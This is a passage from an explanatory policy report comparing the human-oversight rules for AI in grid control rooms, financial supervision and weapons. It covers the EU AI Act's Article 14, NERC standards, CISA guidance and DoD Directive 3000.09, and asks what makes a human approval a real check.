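Article 14 is mainly a rule about design. The provider, the company that makes a high-risk AI system, must build it so that people can effectively oversee it while it is running. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, an online copy with the amendments of July 2026, the people assigned to oversight must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for anomalies
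- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or override or reverse what it produces
- stop it with a button or similar procedure that leaves it in a safe state

Human oversight measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context, so software that acts alone should need stronger controls than software that only advises. Compliance Kit's *Human Oversight (Article 14 EU AI Act)* explains that Article 26(2) requires the deployer, the company that uses the system, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

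The Act sets a minimum number of reviewers for only one use, which is identifying people remotely from biometric data such as their faces. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for some police and border uses. The reviewers don't have to use different sources, so both could rely on the same bad photograph. The Act sets no minimum number of reviewers for a decision to cut off a city's power.

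The AI Act is unusual in mentioning automation bias by name, but its wording is weak. The provider has to enable people to stay aware of the bias but does not have to show that they resist it. A warning in the manual might be enough, whereas the experiments that reduced overreliance changed the timing of the advice or let people practise on its mistakes. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, argue that the Act's focus on providers neglects causes of the bias in a system's design and context of use. They want the technical standards that accompany the Act to draw on research into automation bias, and deployers to be held accountable as well as providers.

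Regulators will also find it hard to check compliance. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) notes that there is no clear standard for effective oversight or for how well an overseer must understand a system's limits.

### Which control-room tools are high-risk?

The Act excludes AI used only for military, defence or national security purposes. Its list of high-risk uses doesn't include trading, and it explicitly excludes software that detects financial fraud. So of the grid controller, the payments supervisor and the battle manager, only the grid controller is likely to benefit from Article 14, and only with some tools.

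For the grid, the list covers AI used as a safety component in supplying electricity. The Commission published draft guidelines on what this means in May 2026. McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), a law firm's summary, explains that a system must meet three conditions:

1. Its maker intends it as a safety component, which means that it directly protects the physical integrity of the infrastructure.
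2. Its use concerns the management and operation of one of the listed kinds of infrastructure.
3. The company using it has been officially designated a "critical entity" under a separate EU directive.

Because of the third condition, the same software can be high-risk at one grid company and unregulated at a smaller one next door.

The first condition is harder to apply. The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* gives these examples for electricity, among others:

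| High-risk | Not high-risk |
|---|---|
| Detecting anomalies in grid data to support decisions on load distribution, stability or shutdown | Detecting anomalies in grid data for an operator to check |
| Cameras, radar and drone controls that protect a site | Warning the control centre of a likely outage, so that the operator can switch loads |
| | Forecasting demand or grid imbalances |

The top two examples are very hard to tell apart because in both, software detects something odd in live grid data and a person decides what to do. The Commission leaves out the outage warning because it is only one precaution among several and merely adds to the operator's options. But a tool that supports decisions on grid stability also adds to the operator's options.

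The Commission adds that a wrong warning would not itself cause an outage. That is true of a single false alarm, but not necessarily of a failure to warn operators about a real problem, as happened with FirstEnergy's alarm software in 2003. An outage predictor that operators have used successfully for two years could mislead them in the same way, even if they bought it as only one precaution among several.

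Even more surprisingly, the Commission leaves out imbalance forecasts. It accepts that a faulty forecast could affect grid stability and disrupt the electricity supply, but considers the link to harm indirect. None of its examples covers software that orders the balancing energy itself, as Swissgrid's Optimizer does in Switzerland, which is outside the EU. GridOptions has no machine learning, so it may not count as AI, depending on how regulators read the Act's definition.

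The Act's duty on automation bias may not cover many of the tools that most need it. Article 14 applies that duty particularly to systems that give people information or recommendations. But under the draft guidelines, a grid tool that only informs or recommends may well not count as high-risk, in which case Article 14 doesn't apply.

The examples could still change. The consultation closed on 23 July 2026, and the Commission has promised a final version by the end of the year, according to Secure Privacy (2026), which sells compliance software. Even then, the guidelines won't be binding. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) state that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

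### When the EU duties start

These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them less than a month before that date. They will now apply to the listed uses, including electricity, from 2 December 2027, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. AI built into products already covered by EU safety rules has until 2 August 2028.

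Many tools will have longer to comply. McCann FitzGerald explains that a high-risk system already in use before 2 December 2027 is exempt from the Act unless its design changes significantly. If public authorities use it, it must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. A private grid company that installs an anomaly detector in 2027 could therefore run it for years without meeting Article 14. The company would also have a reason to avoid major design improvements, since they would bring the tool under the Act. Machine-learning tools usually need frequent updates, though, so many will probably come under it eventually.

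### What binds grid operators in North America

NERC's binding standards regulate grid companies and their staff whatever software they use. Several of the requirements matter for operators who work with AI:

- Each transmission operator must act to keep its area reliable, either directly or by instructing others. Those who receive an instruction must follow it unless that is physically impossible or would break safety, equipment or legal requirements.
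- It must make sure that a real-time assessment takes place at least every 30 minutes.
- Its control-room staff must have the authority to approve planned outages of their own monitoring tools.
- It must have a separate monitor that tells staff when the alarm software has failed.
- People in real-time posts must hold a NERC certificate, and their employer must check that each of them can perform the reliability tasks of the job.

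The rules on monitoring tools and alarm software address what went wrong at FirstEnergy. They would be just as useful for an AI tool that ranks or hides alarms.

The standards are strong on authority and competence, but they don't cover how an operator should treat a recommendation. A company can show that it met the 30-minute rule with dated computer logs, which prove that the assessment ran but not that anyone understood the result. Employers also have six months after a task changes to check that staff can do it the new way, so an operator could work with a new AI assistant for most of that time before anyone tests whether they can spot its mistakes.

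NERC published a white paper in 2024 on the use of AI in real-time operations. According to a summary by the American Public Power Association, a trade body for publicly owned utilities, the paper describes a rush of research and new products as the grid becomes more complicated. The paper is not binding on utilities.

### What the security agencies recommend

*Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) gives more detailed, voluntary guidance. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, wrote it with eight other security and law-enforcement bodies, and the nine come from seven countries. Operational technology means the computers that control physical equipment, such as pumps, turbines and circuit breakers.

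CISA's central recommendation is to limit AI's active control of infrastructure equipment without a human in the loop. It warns that when AI controls equipment directly, a problem can escalate before operators notice it. It also says that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions", because they can hallucinate. Models have improved greatly since December 2025, but even a model that invents a reading once in 10,000 answers could be too risky to use when deciding whether to shut down a plant.

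CISA's advice doesn't call for a person to approve every action. It mainly covers machine learning, language models and AI agents, not the fixed logic inside most protective relays. CISA also warns that AI may not meet the strict timing needs of control systems, so conventional automation is the natural choice for actions that must happen within a second. For slower actions, engineers can set safety limits that make an AI system stop and ask a person.

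Several other recommendations deal with weaknesses in human oversight that Article 14 leaves vague:

- Operators should learn to check AI output against other evidence, such as a separate temperature sensor, a voltage reading or their own senses.
- Companies should find out how a tool's false positives compare with the number of real faults.
- They should keep manual skills in practice and be able to return to conventional or manual control if the AI fails.
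- Logs should record the AI's inputs, outputs and decisions under an identity distinct from any human user.
- Contracts should give the operator control over when to disable AI features, and vendors should disclose any sign that their AI can give improper advice.

The recommendation to check other evidence is the most valuable, since it gives the reviewer an independent source. Giving the AI its own identity in the logs would help investigators after an accident, because if it acts under an operator's login, they can't tell which of the two opened a breaker.

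The guidance is less precise about how good the human check has to be. In its worked example, a company considers using AI to predict generator failures 30 days in advance. The success targets are 25% less downtime, 15% lower maintenance costs and a 10% gain in equipment effectiveness. False alarms should be "rare", but the example gives no number for this and no target for how often staff catch a wrong prediction. A company could meet all the numerical targets even if its engineers approved everything the software suggested.

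CISA also encourages operators to ask AI for explanations, but admits it is an open question whether current explanation techniques are good enough for this kind of equipment.

### Human judgment over weapons

The Pentagon issued its main rule on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, in 2012 and reissued it in January 2023. The 2023 text requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

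The directive doesn't require a person to approve every shot, though it is often misread that way. In a 2018 paper for United Nations talks, the US government explained that the appropriate level of human judgment varies with the weapon and the situation, and that judgment doesn't require manual control. A commander might exercise it by deciding when and where to switch a system on. A Patriot battery in automatic mode could therefore comply, as long as its crew can supervise and stop it. The directive also exempts some supervised defensive systems from the senior review that other autonomous weapons need, because these systems may face attacks too fast or too large for people to handle one by one.

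The directive requires controls that trained operators can readily understand, that show the system's status and that include clear procedures for turning functions on and off. The armed forces must also test the weapons realistically and train the people who use them. These requirements cover mode confusion and poor training, both of which contributed to the Patriot deaths of 2003.

However, the directive covers weapon systems, and decision-support software such as Maven generally isn't one. The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. A semi-autonomous weapon engages targets that an operator has selected, and it can also point out possible targets to the operator. The directive applies when that function is part of a missile system. It probably doesn't apply to separate software that sends a list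 of possible targets to a planning staff, who choose one and order another unit to strike it, although it may apply to the missile.

Other rules partly fill the gap. The law of war requires commanders to take feasible precautions to verify that a target is military, whether a person or software suggested it. The ethical principles for AI that the Pentagon adopted in 2020 covered software that only recommends, and called for appropriate judgment and care from the people who use it. But neither specifies how long a reviewer should have or what the reviewer should look at besides the recommendation, which were the open questions after the strike on the school in Minab.

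Witnesses told Congress on 16 September 2026 that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over decisions made with AI (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Admiral Cooper gave an assurance during the Iran campaign that people would always make the final decision. Both claims can be true, because a person can make every final decision and still have too little time or information to change any of them. Review times and refusal rates would help show whether that happened, and the Pentagon could publish them without naming a target.

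### Who answers for a mistake?

These rules mostly hold organisations responsible, not the person on shift. The AI Act allows fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, for providers and deployers that breach its high-risk duties. NERC's penalties also fall on companies. CISA's guidance states that humans are ultimately responsible for safety, and recommends that companies define who does what before an accident to avoid confusion about liability afterwards.

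Military rules place responsibility more directly on individuals. Under Directive 3000.09, anyone who authorises, directs or operates these weapons must do so with appropriate care and in line with the law of war and the rules of engagement. But following the rules can protect people from blame, as it protected the Patriot crew that shot down the British Tornado.

It is reasonable to hold organisations responsible, because they choose the tool, the staffing and the deadlines. However, a company may try to defend itself by pointing to the operator's approval. If an operator has ten seconds to approve a plan that takes three minutes to check, the approval puts the operator's name on the decision without improving it.

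### Four conditions for a real check

An approval is a real check only if the person has enough time, good information, the competence to judge, and real power to refuse. The binding rules cover these conditions unevenly:

| Condition | EU AI Act | NERC standards | Directive 3000.09 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Not mentioned | Assessment every 30 minutes | Not mentioned |
| Information | Output that people can interpret | Checks on data quality and alarm software | Clear display of system status |
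| Competence | Trained people, assigned by the deployer | Certificate and task checks | Training |
| Power to refuse | Override and stop functions | Authority over the grid | Procedure to deactivate functions |

None of these rules sets a minimum time for a person to review a recommendation. The EU's five-second rule for trading alerts applies to the software, and NERC's 30 minutes is the maximum interval between studies. Evidence on review times would be easy to collect because the AI Act already requires high-risk systems to log events automatically. If a recommendation is 60 words long and an operator reads 240 words a minute, reading it takes 15 seconds. If 700 of 1,000 approvals came within 15 seconds, most of the recommendations were probably approved without being read in full. A quick approval can still be sound if the operator had already thought of the same remedy, so the figure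 is only a reason for a manager to look closer.

The AI Act requires providers to document the measures that help people interpret a system's output, which is evidence about the design. Providers of infrastructure systems normally carry out the conformity assessment themselves, so no outside body has to test beforehand whether real operators interpret the output correctly. NERC requires companies to have evidence of their data quality procedures. The Pentagon has to test its weapons realistically, which comes closer to testing the operator and machine together. None of these three sets of rules requires that the person who approves an action have a second, independent source of information.

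NERC has the strictest requirements for proving competence, since a company must be able to produce certificates and training records. These documents show that someone can run a grid, but not that they can recognise bad advice from a particular tool. A simulator session with deliberately wrong recommendations would test that ability.

Power to refuse is the hardest condition to prove, because having a stop button doesn't mean operators feel free to press it. Refusal rates can help. Suppose a tool makes 1,000 recommendations and later checks show that 50 were wrong. If operators refused only ten recommendations, they accepted at least 40 wrong ones. The reason might be poor information, lack of time or pressure to agree. Managers add to that pressure if they require a written explanation for each refusal but not for approvals, or if they set a target for how often staff use the tool, as Swissgrid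 did with its Optimizer. None of the binding rules in the table requires a company to report how often its operators refuse, or what happens to them when they do.
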